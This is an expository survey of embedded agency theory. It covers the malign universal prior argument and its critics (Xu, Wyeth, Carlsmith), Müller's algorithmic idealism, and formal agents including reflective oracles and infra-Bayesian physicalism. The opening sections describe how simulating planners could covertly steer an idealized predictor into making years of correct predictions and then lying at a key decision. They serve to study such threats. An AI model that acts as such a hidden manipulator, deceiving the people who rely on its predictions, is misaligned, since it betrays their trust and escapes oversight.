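Xu illustrates this with an imaginary programming language in which every letter of a command must be repeated ten times, except inside quotation marks. One command runs quoted text as Python code, so the shortest way to write almost any program is to use that command and write the rest in quoted Python. Similarly, the shortest description of a robot's pictures might involve a different universe that is easy to describe and contains someone with a reason to produce those pictures.

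Xu argues that a program that predicts correctly for years and then outputs a lie needs no extra bits for the lie, because the lie isn't written into it. The program contains only some laws, a starting state and a place to read from, and the planners think of the lie themselves.

Xu also guesses at the program sizes involved, using Conway's Game of Life, which can carry out any computation on a grid of cells that turn on and off under fixed rules. He puts the rules at about 4 bytes, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life at 8, and the instructions for reading data out of the grid at 2. He rounds the total up to 16 bytes and suggests a range of 10 to 1,000. But he thinks it takes at least a million bytes of data to establish that someone is using this version of the prior for an important decision. A program that long has plenty of room to specify planners who care about that particular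 decision.

The planners can also ignore universes without life and universes whose version of the prior gives them little weight. Xu guesses that they would care about between one in a million and one in a billion versions of the prior, and about one decision in a thousand. If they put all their predictive effort into those cases, their weight there would grow by a factor of between a billion and a trillion. That is 30 to 40 bits, more than the 20 bits that decided the outcome in the invented table.

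### Why an embedded reasoner would be harder to fool

Wyeth was long skeptical of this argument. He thought that if the universal prior gives simulators significant weight, everyone else should take them seriously too, and it would be odd to call this an attack. He changed his mind partly because he saw that Solomonoff induction does not assume it is running on a computer. The fact that its data reach a reasoner is therefore surprising and needs an explanation, and a sender interested in reasoners could be that explanation.

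In the table, this surprise is the 100 bits for singling out data that reach a reasoner. An agent that assumed it was a physical reasoner would not need them, and might not need the sender's 50 bits for finding the data either. Dropping both would leave 600 bits for the ordinary workshop and 630 for the sender, a difference due only to the laws, and the agent would favor the ordinary workshop by about a billion to one.

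Wyeth compares Solomonoff induction to a Cartesian dualist who reasons that anyone is unlikely to be a thinking being instead of a rock. The dualist concludes that a thinking being must have made the universe and takes a personal interest in him. Wyeth sums this up as "I think, therefore God exists" and notes that Descartes tried to argue something similar.

An embedded reasoner could still worry about simulators for other reasons. In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, David Matolcsi holds that Christiano's argument doesn't need Solomonoff induction and that a more general argument can replace it. If he is right, embedding would remove only the part of the worry that comes from the 100 bits.

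### Doubts about the senders

Wyeth calls the universe with the predictor Predictoria and the universe with the simulators Adversaria. Wei Dai defended the argument with a case in which both have the same laws and Adversaria runs a trillion copies of Predictoria. He thought each copy should have about the same weight as the original, so the copies together would far outweigh it. But a trillion is about $2^{40}$, so the copies together outweigh the original only if specifying one of them takes fewer than about 40 bits more than specifying the original.

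Adversaria also needs simple laws and life that evolves fairly early, because a pointer to a very late moment may be long. Xu answers, correctly, that some enormous numbers have short descriptions, but the moment when a particular simulation runs need not be one of them. Adversaria's inhabitants also have to care a great deal about other universes and have a lot of computing power to spare. They may also have to coordinate with rivals trying the same thing.

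Xu considers whether rivals with different goals would cancel one another out. He suggests that a hundred equally powerful civilizations could each act with a probability of 1%, so each would get a hundredth of the influence on average. That requires them to agree on a scheme without any contact, and any of them could do better by cheating. His more persuasive answer is that the simplest universe whose inhabitants care about a given decision may far outweigh the rest.

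Each intervention also has to happen at a particular moment, and specifying that moment takes bits in the program. Only a few moments have short descriptions, so they become rarer as time goes on, and each one that passes without an intervention is evidence against the senders. Wyeth concludes that Predictoria should eventually learn that it is not in a simulation of this kind, but he adds that this could take many years and that the fear might return around important decisions.

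In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raises a more basic doubt about Christiano's argument, which they say has never made sense to them. No program can compute the universal prior, and the senders live inside a program. The argument requires a gap between the power needed to use the prior and the power needed to understand it well enough to control it. A commenter replied that such gaps are very common, since almost every problem has both slow and fast solutions. Hutter's work on AIXI supports the commenter to some extent, because he proved a good deal about an agent he could never run. But proving a general theorem about AIXI is much less than forecasting one prediction in one universe.

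A commenter on Wyeth's post suggested that an agent could refuse to do what simulators want, which would leave them no reason to simulate it. Another replied that the agent can't know when it is refusing, because its picture of the situation comes from its prior, and beliefs that come from a malign program look like any other beliefs.

A real robot could only run an approximation, and it is unclear whether the argument still applies. One commenter preferred to consider a version that excludes programs above a fixed length and running time. Someone objected that a time limit would usually exclude the real universe too, because it takes so much computation. A program that computes Adversaria and then a detailed copy of the real universe inside it would be even slower. The remaining programs would be shortcuts that predict well for reasons nobody has examined, and the objector worried that some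 might have goals of their own. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

### Which machine measures the length

All of these lengths depend on the universal machine that runs the programs. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that someone who wants to predict that a desk is about to turn into an elephant can design a machine whose shortest programs print that prediction. Wei Dai's *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* asks whether this freedom to choose the machine means that complexity is subjective.

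The usual defense, which Neth (2022) reports in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, is that the priors for different machines converge as more data come in. Carlsmith isn't much comforted by a guarantee that the error is finite. He compares it to a student's excuse that she would have finished her missing homework in some finite amount of time. Convergence also concerns predictions, so it doesn't help us choose between a workshop and a sender that have always printed the same pictures. A program that translates between two ordinary programming languages would be far longer than 20 bits, so a change of machine could reverse the result in the table.

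An engineer might use this freedom to choose a machine on which senders need long descriptions. Xu expects the planners to use it too, by looking for universes whose version of the prior gives the planners' own world a short description. He thinks the prior is malign if even one suitable universe of planners exists. The engineer would therefore have to rule out every such universe, and no one knows how to list them.

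Besides his doubts about the choice of machine, Carlsmith isn't convinced that the shortest programs consist of a world followed by a "claw", his term for the part of a program that picks out the data. Perhaps the same bits could do both jobs, for instance by encoding the laws of physics and also serving as coordinates for finding the data. An agent whose prior favours short programs would then have reason to expect to be at that odd location. He suspects that people notice two or three ways of generating an observer's data and forget how many other programs there are.

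Even if the shortest programs have claws, nobody knows which claw is shortest. In one of Carlsmith's examples, God flips a coin and, if it lands heads, makes ten identical people in ten rooms. The rooms are numbered with the first ten primes from left to right, and each has a hat, with the hats getting bigger from right to left. A pigeon on every second hat sings Britney Spears songs, each less popular than the last. A person wondering which room they are in would have to know whether the shortest claw uses primes, hats or pigeons. Carlsmith says that a quick Bayesian estimate feels like a rough version of the ideal calculation, but that when he tries to apply the universal prior to a case like this, he is only guessing the ideal calculation's result.

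This seems to me the most damaging reply. It undermines both Christiano's conclusion that simulators would have a large share of the prior and any confident claim that the ordinary workshop would win. Solomonoff induction contains nothing that reliably favors an ordinary world over a sender, because it scores programs only on their length and output. Carlsmith notes that it might settle on a program in which the Game of Life simulates all of known physics. An agent using that program would predict its pictures perfectly but might be quite wrong about what lies behind them.

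### Taking the next observation as basic

A defender of the projector could reply that there is nothing more to be right about. The physicist Markus Müller has developed this position further than anyone in the dispute over AIXI. *Algorithmic Idealism* (Müller, 2026) replaces "What is the case in the world?" with "What will I observe next?" as the basic question of physics.

Part of Müller's motivation comes from quantum theory. Physicists disagree about what a quantum state implies about a particle before anyone measures it, but they agree on how to use the state to predict the result of a measurement. The rest comes from questions that a complete description of the world would leave open. He imagines a dying patient who has paid a company to scan his brain and run it as a simulation. The patient asks the doctor whether he will wake up in the computer. The doctor replies that there is a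 human being now and there will be a computer program later, and that there is nothing else to know. Müller thinks that something will happen to the patient, and that a theory should specify what the patient ought to expect.

Boltzmann brains raise a similar problem. In a large or long-lived enough universe, random fluctuations will occasionally produce a working brain with false memories of a normal life. Some cosmological models predict far more of these than ordinary brains. Under those models, if a person should consider themselves equally likely to be any brain with their memories, they are almost certainly a Boltzmann brain and should expect their next experience, if they survive to have one, to be bizarre. But these models predict only how many brains there are. Treating them all as equally likely is an extra assumption, and it gives no clear answer if the number of copies is infinite.

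Müller replaces that assumption with two postulates. The first is that an agent at a given moment is nothing more than its "self state", an abstract pattern that could be the arrangement of connections in a brain. The second is that the next state is random, with the probability that an ideal method of induction would assign to it given the present state. In his simplest model, a self state is a string of bits and each step adds one bit. The probabilities come from Solomonoff induction, which Solomonoff designed as a rule for forming beliefs but which Müller uses as a law of nature.

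The model then has to explain why there seems to be a physical world. For any computable process μ, Müller proves that the agent's experiences will come to follow μ's probabilities with a chance of at least

$$2^{-K(\mu)}$$

If the shortest program for μ has 20 bits, the chance is at least about one in a million, and that minimum halves with each additional bit. An agent is therefore more likely to find itself in what looks like a world with simple laws than in one with complicated laws. Müller thus derives the appearance of the kind of world that ordinary physics assumes. His answer to Carlsmith's elephant is to count as predictions only the results that hold for every universal machine.

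On this view, a person is a pattern that both an ordinary brain and a Boltzmann brain contain, rather than one brain or the other. Their present state is full of orderly memories, so induction predicts another orderly experience, however many Boltzmann brains there are. Müller concludes from the same reasoning that shutting down a simulation does not generally end the lives of those inside it.

Müller admits that nobody else can check predictions like these. He argues that a theory's correct public predictions are evidence for its private ones. That principle is fair, but his theory makes the same public predictions as ordinary physics, so they don't favor it over ordinary physics combined with some other rule about copies.

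Müller's view also changes the consequences of Christiano's argument. If the universal prior is a law of nature, its predictions can't be mistaken, so if programs with meddling simulators dominated it, agents would really experience the meddling. Müller expects signs of a simulation to be improbable because induction favors the continuation of past patterns, but he says that this still needs a rigorous proof in a particular model. Such a proof would have to deal with the same bit counts that Christiano's critics can't settle.

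### What this would excuse in a robot

If Müller is right, an agent's most basic hypotheses can rightly be rules for predicting its next data. The agent would not need a bridge to a physical world, because its data would be fundamental and the world would be a convenient summary of them. It would also have guidance when knowing the facts about the world isn't enough. For example, if engineers plan to copy the workshop robot's program onto a hundred machines and show each copy a different picture, the robot could know every fact about the plan and still need a rule for what to expect next.

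Even a robot's expectation of surviving a hammer blow might be defensible, because in Müller's simplest model every self state has a successor. A robot that predicted another picture after the blow would be wrong about what its owners would see, but not necessarily about what it would experience.

The robot's owners, however, want it to keep sweeping their floor. Müller's theory distinguishes what happens to a self state from its own point of view from what happens to the object that represents it in someone else's world. When the hammer breaks the processor, the object in the workshop stops working and the floor stays dirty. A robot whose goal is a clean floor needs to predict that outcome, whether or not its own experiences continue somewhere else.

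Müller's law describes what happens to agents, whether or not they know the law or can compute it. The theory also doesn't recommend building an agent that reasons as AIXI does, and Müller warns that using the law in practice in place of ordinary physics would be a very bad idea.

The case of the failing memory chip is even less favorable to AIXI. In Müller's framework, an agent is its present state, including its memories, so changing the memories changes the agent. His simplest model can't represent forgetting, because each state contains all the earlier ones. He considers this unrealistic and is working on a version without the restriction. AIXI's definition has the same limitation because its history only grows.

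## Agents computed by the world they predict, 2012–2025

AIXI's history can only grow, because AIXI's definition gives the world no way to alter what is already in it. Since 2012, researchers have defined several agents that the world runs, or that at least appear in their own hypotheses. The test for each agent is whether it can consider that something other than its input, such as a hammer or a failing memory chip, will alter its reasoning.

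### The best program to put into a world

In the delusion-box paper of 2011, the environment could rewrite the agent's code, but an infinitely fast computer outside the environment still ran the code. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) removed the outside computer.

Orseau and Ring started with an agent that outputs an action and a proposal for its next program in each cycle. The environment then decides which program the agent gets. If the workshop robot proposes to keep its program but a hammer breaks a chip, its next program is whatever the remaining chips hold. An environment that can write anything into the agent's memory doesn't need a separate channel for pictures, because a new picture is another change to the memory. Orseau and Ring therefore dropped actions and observations from the model. Finally, they had the environment run the program as well.

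This leaves a sequence π₁, π₂ and so on, where each term is the content of the agent's part of the world at one moment. The best agent is then:

$$\pi^* := \arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{\tilde l}} V(\pi_1)$$

$$V(\pi_{<t}) := \sum_{\pi_t\in\Pi}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

The first line covers every starting program of at most $\tilde l$ bits. In the second line, ρ is the probability that the world produces $\pi_t$ next, given the sequence so far. The utility function u scores the sequence, and $\gamma_t$ sets how much moment t counts. V is the expected total score from that point on. Without the length limit, the best starting program might be infinitely long. After the first moment, the program can grow past this limit, as far as the world allows. The model doesn't need a time limit, because the world determines how much the program computes.

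AIXI's equation has a "max" for every cycle, but this definition has only one, which represents the designers' choice of starting program.

Suppose the robot's designers want a clean floor and expect the robot to run for ten cycles. Program A sweeps in all ten. Program B spends the first cycle pushing the steel case out from under the shelf and sweeps in the other nine. The designers think there is an even chance that a hammer will drop from the shelf after the fifth cycle and smash anything below. They therefore expect program A to sweep for 7.5 cycles on average and program B to sweep for 9, so the formula selects B.

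The formula represents the hammer's effect on the robot's reasoning only in ρ, the designers' description of the world. Program B might contain a detailed model of hammers and chips, or be a fixed list of motor commands with no beliefs. Designers can use the definition to determine which agent is good, but not how that agent should reason.

Orseau and Ring regarded their definition as a way around a hard problem. An embedded agent affects the world just by computing, so to predict the consequences of its actions it would have to predict its own computation. The definition scores every program from outside and selects the one with the highest score. That program deals with self-reference only as far as doing so raises its score.

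They illustrate the definition with an agent in the Game of Life. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a pattern they call its heart, and it scores 1 at every moment the heart survives. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can come in from outside and destroy the heart. The best starting square is the one whose heart lasts longest on average, and nothing in the square has to represent the goal of survival. The heart may drift away from its original cells, and the boundary between the agent and the rest of the grid may disappear.

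No agent can be best in every such world. If the environment can depend on the agent's code, then for any agent there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. "Best" therefore means best under ρ, and Orseau and Ring admit that "we greatly lack insight into ρ". *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that the framework has no formula for computing ρ, because it assumes nothing about how the agent observes its environment.

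Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), studied what could go wrong if such an agent reasoned about its future versions. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) summarizes their results for one model based on formal logic. If the agent trusts its future versions too easily, it can put off an important task forever. For example, a robot may leave a loose screw for tomorrow because it can prove that tomorrow's version will tighten it, and tomorrow's version reasons the same way. If the agent is too strict, it can't justify even an obviously safe rewrite of its code. Yudkowsky had raised the same obstacle, which comes from Löb's theorem, when he discussed updateless successors.

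### Stating the induction problem from inside

Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, asked what an agent inside its world would have to be good at. He began by restating Solomonoff's problem as a contest between predictors:

$$SI(A) := \sum_{M\in\mathcal{T}} 2^{-\langle M\rangle}\, S_M(A)$$

Here A is a predictor, and M is any Turing machine that prints bits. $S_M(A)$ is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities A gave to the bits M printed, so a predictor that was confident and right loses little. The weights are Solomonoff's, and ⟨M⟩ is the length of M's description. Anyone who sets up such a contest has to choose the environments, the scoring rule and the weights. Soares argued that nobody knew how to make any of these choices for a predictor that is part of its environment.

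Most Turing machines don't contain the predictor, so it would be strange to test it on all of them. But nobody had a satisfactory definition of what it means for a machine to contain an algorithm. The test environments also have to include the real one, which is hard to ensure because scientists have been wrong about its laws before.

Scoring is harder too, because the predictor can change what it will have to predict. The workshop robot could paint over its lens and then predict every picture perfectly. It could also build a new sensor, which would give it more to predict and more chances to be wrong. The weights should favor simple worlds, but it isn't obvious how to measure a world's simplicity.

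Orseau and Ring's definition doesn't answer these questions. Soares pointed out that it requires the designers to supply ρ, which already contains their beliefs about the environment, but a theory of induction is supposed to explain how to reach such beliefs.

Solomonoff's method works because it is larger than anything it predicts. If its running time were limited, it would assign zero probability to its own existence, for the same reason Hutter's bounded agent does. An embedded agent therefore has to reason about a world it can't compute. This requires a theory of logical uncertainty, which Soares said did not yet exist.

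*The World Is Bigger!* (2025) formalizes this limit on size. It describes a world whose local rules can carry out any algorithm, and it defines an agent as an automaton that those rules simulate, with regions of the world's state serving as its input, output and internal state. It shows that the agent's capacity can't exceed the size of its internal state, however large the world is.

Soares also invented a game that an outside agent can't play. A box contains ten prizes, and the agent can either take one or crack the box open and take all ten. Cracking it requires a very long calculation, and if the box's thermometer detects too much heat from the agent, the box destroys everything inside. An agent that stays cool therefore gets 1 or 10 prizes, depending on its action, while one that overheats gets 0 whatever it does.

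Suppose two robots send the box the same correct code. One computed it on an efficient chip and gets ten prizes, but the other gets nothing because its chip ran hot. In Hutter's model, the environment receives only the agent's actions, so the prize can't depend on how hot the chip ran. AIXI might learn from experience that the code tends to fail, but none of its hypotheses takes the heat from its own computation as an input.

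The game also makes it hard to say what an agent could have done. Whether a cleverer program could crack the box without overheating depends on the robot's hardware. If the robot and the world are both deterministic, the robot will do only one thing, and there is no agreed way to work out what would have happened if it had done something else.

Physical side effects of this kind have surprised engineers. Soares mentions an experiment by Bird and Layzell in which an automated search was supposed to design an oscillating circuit. The search instead turned the circuit board's tracks into a radio that picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers.

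### The machine that does the opposite

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) set aside limits on computing power and considered whether a perfect reasoner could be part of the world it reasons about. Ordinary programs run into trouble even in Matching Pennies, a child's game in which two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. If both players are programs that know each other's code, each might try to predict the other by running it, but then each simulation would start another and neither program would ever finish. Even if they could predict each other correctly, no pair of choices would be consistent, because the losing player would always want to switch.

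Their solution is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that use the device. Given a program M and a probability p, the oracle O reports whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p:

$$\mathbb{P}(M^O()=1)>p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,p)=1$$

$$\mathbb{P}(M^O()=1)<p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,p)=0$$

If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer or choose at random.

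This freedom is what saves it from contradiction. Consider a machine that asks the oracle whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0, and then does the opposite:

$$M^O() = 1 - O(M,\,0.5)$$

If the oracle always answers 1, the machine always outputs 0, so the oracle is wrong. It is also wrong if it always answers 0, because the machine then always outputs 1. Answering 1 with probability 0.7 fails too, because the machine would then output 1 with probability 0.3, and the rule requires the oracle to always answer 0 when that probability is below 1/2. The oracle is consistent only if it answers 1 with probability 1/2. The machine then also outputs 1 with probability 1/2, and the rule allows a random answer in that case. Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove that some oracle answers every such question consistently.

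They then build an agent from the oracle. A world program W describes everything that happens, including the agent's own program A running somewhere inside it. To choose between actions 0 and 1, the agent considers what the world would be like if only its output were different. It uses a coin whose chance of landing on 1 is

$$\frac{u(W_A(1)) - u(W_A(0)) + 1}{2}$$

where u is the agent's utility function, and it asks the oracle whether that chance is above one half. Suppose action 0 earns \$20, with a utility of 1, and action 1 earns \$15, with a utility of 0.75. The chance is then 0.375, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent takes the \$20.

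If several such agents meet, each is an ordinary part of the others' world. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the agents play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. In Matching Pennies, the oracle's random answers make each player choose heads half the time.

This agent comes close to passing the test. Its hypotheses include its own program and return a description of what happened rather than a picture. A world program could therefore describe a hammer wrecking the robot's processor tomorrow, so that the floor stays dirty, and the robot could act today to prevent it.

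The robot's reasoning today, by contrast, consists of a single question to the oracle. The oracle is part of the assumed laws of physics, so a hammer can't damage it. When the robot compares two actions, it changes only its output and holds everything else constant, including the heat from its chips. In Soares's game, it would treat the temperature as fixed and miss that a different way of thinking would have kept the box cool.

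The model also leaves out learning. The agent starts with probabilities for its hypotheses and acts once, without receiving any data. Fallenstein and colleagues suggested that an oracle version of Solomonoff induction could describe a predictor inside the environment it predicts, but left the details to later work.

### A class of worlds that contains its own reasoners

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) added learning to the earlier models. An agent's prior has a grain of truth if it assigns positive probability to what the other agents actually do. Without a grain of truth, the agent may never learn to predict them.

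Some small sets of strategies contain the best response to any belief about which of them an opponent uses. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting in any one round, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. One such set consists of the strategies that cooperate until a certain round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. If we add tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best strategy is no longer in the set, and adding the missing strategy changes what is best again. A reasoner usually has to be more powerful than anything it reasons about, which is why AIXI's hypotheses do not include AIXI itself.

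Leike and colleagues defined their class of environments as all programs that can flip coins and query a reflective oracle. A mixture of all these environments, weighted by simplicity, is also in the class. Such a program can also compute the best policy for that mixture, because it can query the oracle to find which of two actions has the higher value. An environment that contains another agent of the same kind is therefore in the class too.

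They also prove that a computer can approximate one such oracle. The procedure settles more and more questions with increasing precision, backtracking whenever it reaches an inconsistency. Its answers eventually approach the correct ones, but there is no way to know when they are close.

A grain of truth doesn't guarantee good play when the agents don't know which game they are in. Suppose one player in Matching Pennies repeats heads, heads, tails, while the other always plays heads and loses two rounds in three. The loser could do much better by changing its play, but if, under its prior, any change will probably lead to a reward of 0 forever, it never tries one. Agents that use Thompson sampling avoid this by repeatedly picking a hypothesis at random, according to its current probability, and acting for a while as if it were true. Leike and colleagues prove that such agents come arbitrarily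 close to a Nash equilibrium in any computable environment. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the construction to agents with more than two possible actions.

These agents still interact with the world only through input and output. An environment takes the history and the agent's latest action and returns probabilities for the next percept. Each agent's environment consists of the shared world and all the other agents' policies, but not its own. The workshop robot could have a correct hypothesis about an identical robot at the next bench, including what a hammer would do to that robot's reasoning. Its hypotheses about itself would still cover only what happens up to the camera cable, not its own reasoning.

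In one respect, Leike and colleagues' oracle-based agents are further from representing death than AIXI is. The probabilities AIXI assigns to its next percept can add up to less than 1, and Martin and colleagues interpreted the missing probability as AIXI's chance of dying. Leike and colleagues have the oracle reassign this probability to percepts, so the total is 1 and none is left to interpret as death.

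### Agents that predict their own actions

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans, Marcus Hutter and colleagues at Google and several universities, describes an agent that predicts its own actions along with its percepts. The agent's hypotheses are called "universes". Each universe λ assigns probabilities to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, so it describes the agent's behavior as well as the environment's.

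The agent mixes these universes according to their current weights w. With h for the history and a for the next action, its prediction of its own action, called the self-model, is

$$\rho(a\mid h)=\sum_{\lambda} w(\lambda\mid h)\,\lambda(a\mid h)$$

(This ρ is the agent's own mixture, not the designers' distribution in Orseau and Ring's formula.) After acting, the agent updates on what it has done:

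$$w(\lambda\mid ha)=w(\lambda\mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a\mid h)}{\rho(a\mid h)}$$

It then updates on the percept in the same way, whereas AIXI updates only on percepts. An earlier variant, Self-AIXI, also predicts its own actions but keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment, so neither can be evidence for the other.

Suppose the workshop robot and its twin run the same program, and the robot considers two universes equally likely. In one, each robot puts its tools away with probability 0.9, and in the other, with probability 0.1. If the robot puts its tools away, its probability for the first universe rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and its probability that its twin will also put its tools away rises from 0.5 to 0.82. If it leaves its tools out, its probability that the twin will put its tools away falls to 0.18. An agent that didn't learn from its own actions would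 keep this probability at 0.5 in both cases.

The agent uses these predictions to pick the action that would be evidence for the best outcome, an approach philosophers call evidential decision theory. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, such an agent can cooperate, because its own cooperation is evidence that the copy will cooperate too. Causal decision theory recommends defecting, because the choice has no effect on the copy. Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential theory partly because it allows this cooperation and partly because it suits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities.

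Their central theorem is that if the mixture gives the true universe a grain of truth, its predictions converge to the true probabilities of both the agent's own actions and its percepts. They also prove that such agents converge to approximate "subjective embedded equilibria", in which each agent does the best it can given its beliefs about how its behavior relates to everyone else's. A third result is that, under a Solomonoff prior, an agent's own policy always carries some information about its environment, because a universe with similar agents has a shorter description than one in which every agent is different.

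The grain of truth assumption, that the prior includes the true universe, is stronger here than in ordinary prediction. A forecaster's prior has no effect on the weather, but the true universe contains this agent, whose actions depend on its prior. Changing the prior therefore changes the universe that the prior has to include. Wyeth and Hutter's joint AIXI, which also predicts actions and percepts together, fails because its own behavior lies outside its hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues solve the problem with reflective oracles and a new construction, the reflective universal inductor, which predicts universes whose inhabitants use the same inductor. Both are idealizations for studying agents.

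The agent is also closer to a Cartesian one than the word "universe" suggests. Meulemans and colleagues concede that a conventional agent would behave like their ideal planner if it were given a single environment that returns the same predictions. They reply that the conventional agent would be certain of its environment while theirs remains uncertain, which matters when an agent uses its uncertainty to decide what to explore. But a universe in their sense is a set of probabilities for actions and percepts, which doesn't have to represent chips or hammers.

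The robot has a failing memory chip that will make it forget where the broom is. It earns 99 with the repair but only 50 without it. Predicting its own actions could still help this robot. The ideal planner of Meulemans and colleagues skips the repair, as AIXI does, because it searches over all possible policies and ignores its self-model.

They also define a simpler agent, which plans only its next action and uses the self-model to predict what it will do afterwards. If its self-model predicts the forgetting, this agent values sweeping at 50 and makes the repair. Unlike a Cartesian agent, it might learn to expect the forgetting by watching its twin's chip fail, because a universe in which both robots have the same weakness is simpler than one in which only the twin has it.

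This is the closest any of these learning agents comes to passing the test, but it represents damage to the robot's reasoning only as a change in its behavior. The formulas for updating the weights use the complete history of actions and percepts, and no universe can interfere with that calculation. If the failing chip replaced the memory of a dirty floor with a memory of a clean one, the robot would update on a history that never happened. The formulas can't represent this error because they use the same variable, h, for what happened and what the agent remembers.

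## Infra-Bayesian physicalism, 2021–2025

To represent a false memory, an agent must be able to distinguish what it remembers from what happened. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) makes this possible by starting with a description of the whole world instead of a history of actions and percepts. The agent knows its own source code and works out where in that world the code is running, if anywhere, and on what inputs. This is the most developed attempt to replace projector hypotheses. It relies on infra-Bayesianism, Kosoy and Appel's earlier theory of how to form beliefs and make decisions when some things are too uncertain for exact probabilities.

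### Beliefs that leave something open

An ordinary Bayesian agent has a single probability distribution. An infra-Bayesian agent has a set of them, and it doesn't consider any member of the set more likely than another. It judges each action by the distribution that makes the action turn out worst, and picks the action with the best worst case:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a\,\min_{\mu\in C}\,\mathbf{E}_\mu[u(a)]$$

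Here C is the set of distributions, μ is one of them, and the last term is the average utility of action a under μ.

Suppose the workshop robot receives a sequence of bits. The even-numbered bits alternate between 1 and 0, and the robot knows nothing about the odd-numbered ones. Its set C contains every distribution in which the even bits follow this rule. Before each bit, the robot can pass or bet on the bit's value, winning or losing 1. At an even position, betting on the rule earns 1 under every distribution in C. At an odd position, C includes a distribution in which the next bit is certainly 0 and one in which it is certainly 1. Either bet could therefore lose 1, so the robot passes. It earns 1 for every two bits, whatever the odd bits are.

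Filan asked Kosoy why the robot shouldn't just average over the set, for example by treating the odd bits as coin flips. She replied that this would make it an ordinary Bayesian again, and that wrong assumptions about the odd bits can ruin a Bayesian's beliefs about the even ones.

For example, suppose a Bayesian robot starts with two equally likely hypotheses. Hypothesis A has the right rule for the even bits but gives each odd bit only a 0.1 chance of being a 1. Hypothesis B treats every bit as a fair coin. If every odd bit is a 1, each even bit doubles the odds in favor of A, and each odd bit divides them by five. After ten pairs of bits, the robot favors B by about 9,500 to 1. It then has almost no confidence in the rule for the even bits, although the rule has been right every time.

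The robot could avoid this by adding more hypotheses about the odd bits, if one of them was right. But an embedded agent can't count on that, because it has no room for a complete description of its world. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* calls an environment "non-realizable" if the agent does not or cannot consider it possible at the start. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can still be true of such an environment, because it can describe the even bits and leave the odd bits unspecified.

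The agent isn't pessimistic about everything. It gives its hypotheses ordinary prior probabilities and assumes the worst only about what each hypothesis leaves open.

### Physical states and the outputs of programs

Each of Kosoy and Appel's hypotheses has its own set of physical states, Φ, where a state is a complete history of the universe. One hypothesis might describe the workshop in terms of hammers and shelves, and another in terms of quantum fields.

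The hypotheses also cover mathematical facts, expressed as the outputs of programs. Γ is the set of possible combinations of outputs from all the programs the agent considers. If there are three programs and each returns a 0 or a 1, Γ has eight elements. Only one combination is correct, but an agent that hasn't run the programs doesn't know which. Some programs never finish, but each element of Γ assigns them outputs anyway. Kosoy says this does no harm because no observation could contradict those outputs.

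A hypothesis, Θ, is a set of distributions over pairs (y, x), where y is an element of Γ and x is a physical state. This lets it connect mathematics with physics. If a computer in the workshop is testing whether a long number is prime, the robot may not know the answer or what will appear on the screen, but it can know that the two will match.

### One lamp and one program

A simple example has one physical bit, a lamp that is either on or off, and one program, which returns 1 if a certain long number is prime and 0 if it isn't. The robot doesn't know which answer is right. It is trying to determine whether anything in this world is running the program.

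Kosoy and Appel compare what the world would look like if the program returned 0 with what it would look like if the program returned 1. If a computer runs the primality test and lights the lamp for a prime, the two cases look different, so the world must be running the program. If the lamp is broken and always off, the two cases look the same, and the robot has no reason to think the program is running.

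The bridge transform turns this comparison into a calculation. It adds a third item, α, to each pair (y, x). This is the set of outputs that the physical facts leave open. If α is {0, 1}, nothing physical depends on the answer, so the program isn't running. If α is {0}, the physical facts settle that the answer is 0, so the program is running. The transform accepts a triple under the following condition:

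$$(y,\alpha,x)\ \text{is possible}\iff y\in\alpha\ \text{and}\ \Theta\ \text{allows}\ (y',x)\ \text{for every}\ y'\in\alpha$$

The true output must be among those left open, and replacing it with any other output left open must give a pair the hypothesis allows. The full definition applies the same test to probability distributions over triples.

The table shows the result when the number is not prime and the lamp is off.

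| Triple | Lamp lights for a prime | Lamp is always off |
|---|---|---|
| Output 0, α = {0}, lamp off (program running) | Possible | Possible |
| Output 0, α = {0, 1}, lamp off (program not running) | Impossible, because an output of 1 would have lit the lamp | Possible |

The program is definitely running if the lamp works, but it may or may not be running if the lamp is broken. The transform can establish that a program is running, but never that it isn't.

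An unreliable lamp gives an answer in between. Suppose it lights 90% of the time if the number is prime and 20% of the time if it isn't. Kosoy and Appel prove that the highest probability the robot can give to the program not running is

$$1-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x\big|\phi_0(x)-\phi_1(x)\big|$$

where $\phi_0(x)$ and $\phi_1(x)$ are the probabilities of physical state x when the output is 0 and when it is 1. The two probabilities differ by 0.7 both for "on" and for "off", so the result is 0.3. This is the same as a lamp that ignores the program three times in ten and shows its answer the other seven.

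The robot has to apply the transform to each hypothesis separately. Suppose it thinks the lamp is equally likely to light for primes or for non-primes, because an electrician may have crossed the wires. The program is running in both cases. But if the robot merged the two hypotheses first, the lamp would have a 50% chance of being on whether or not the number was prime, and the robot could no longer tell that the program was running.

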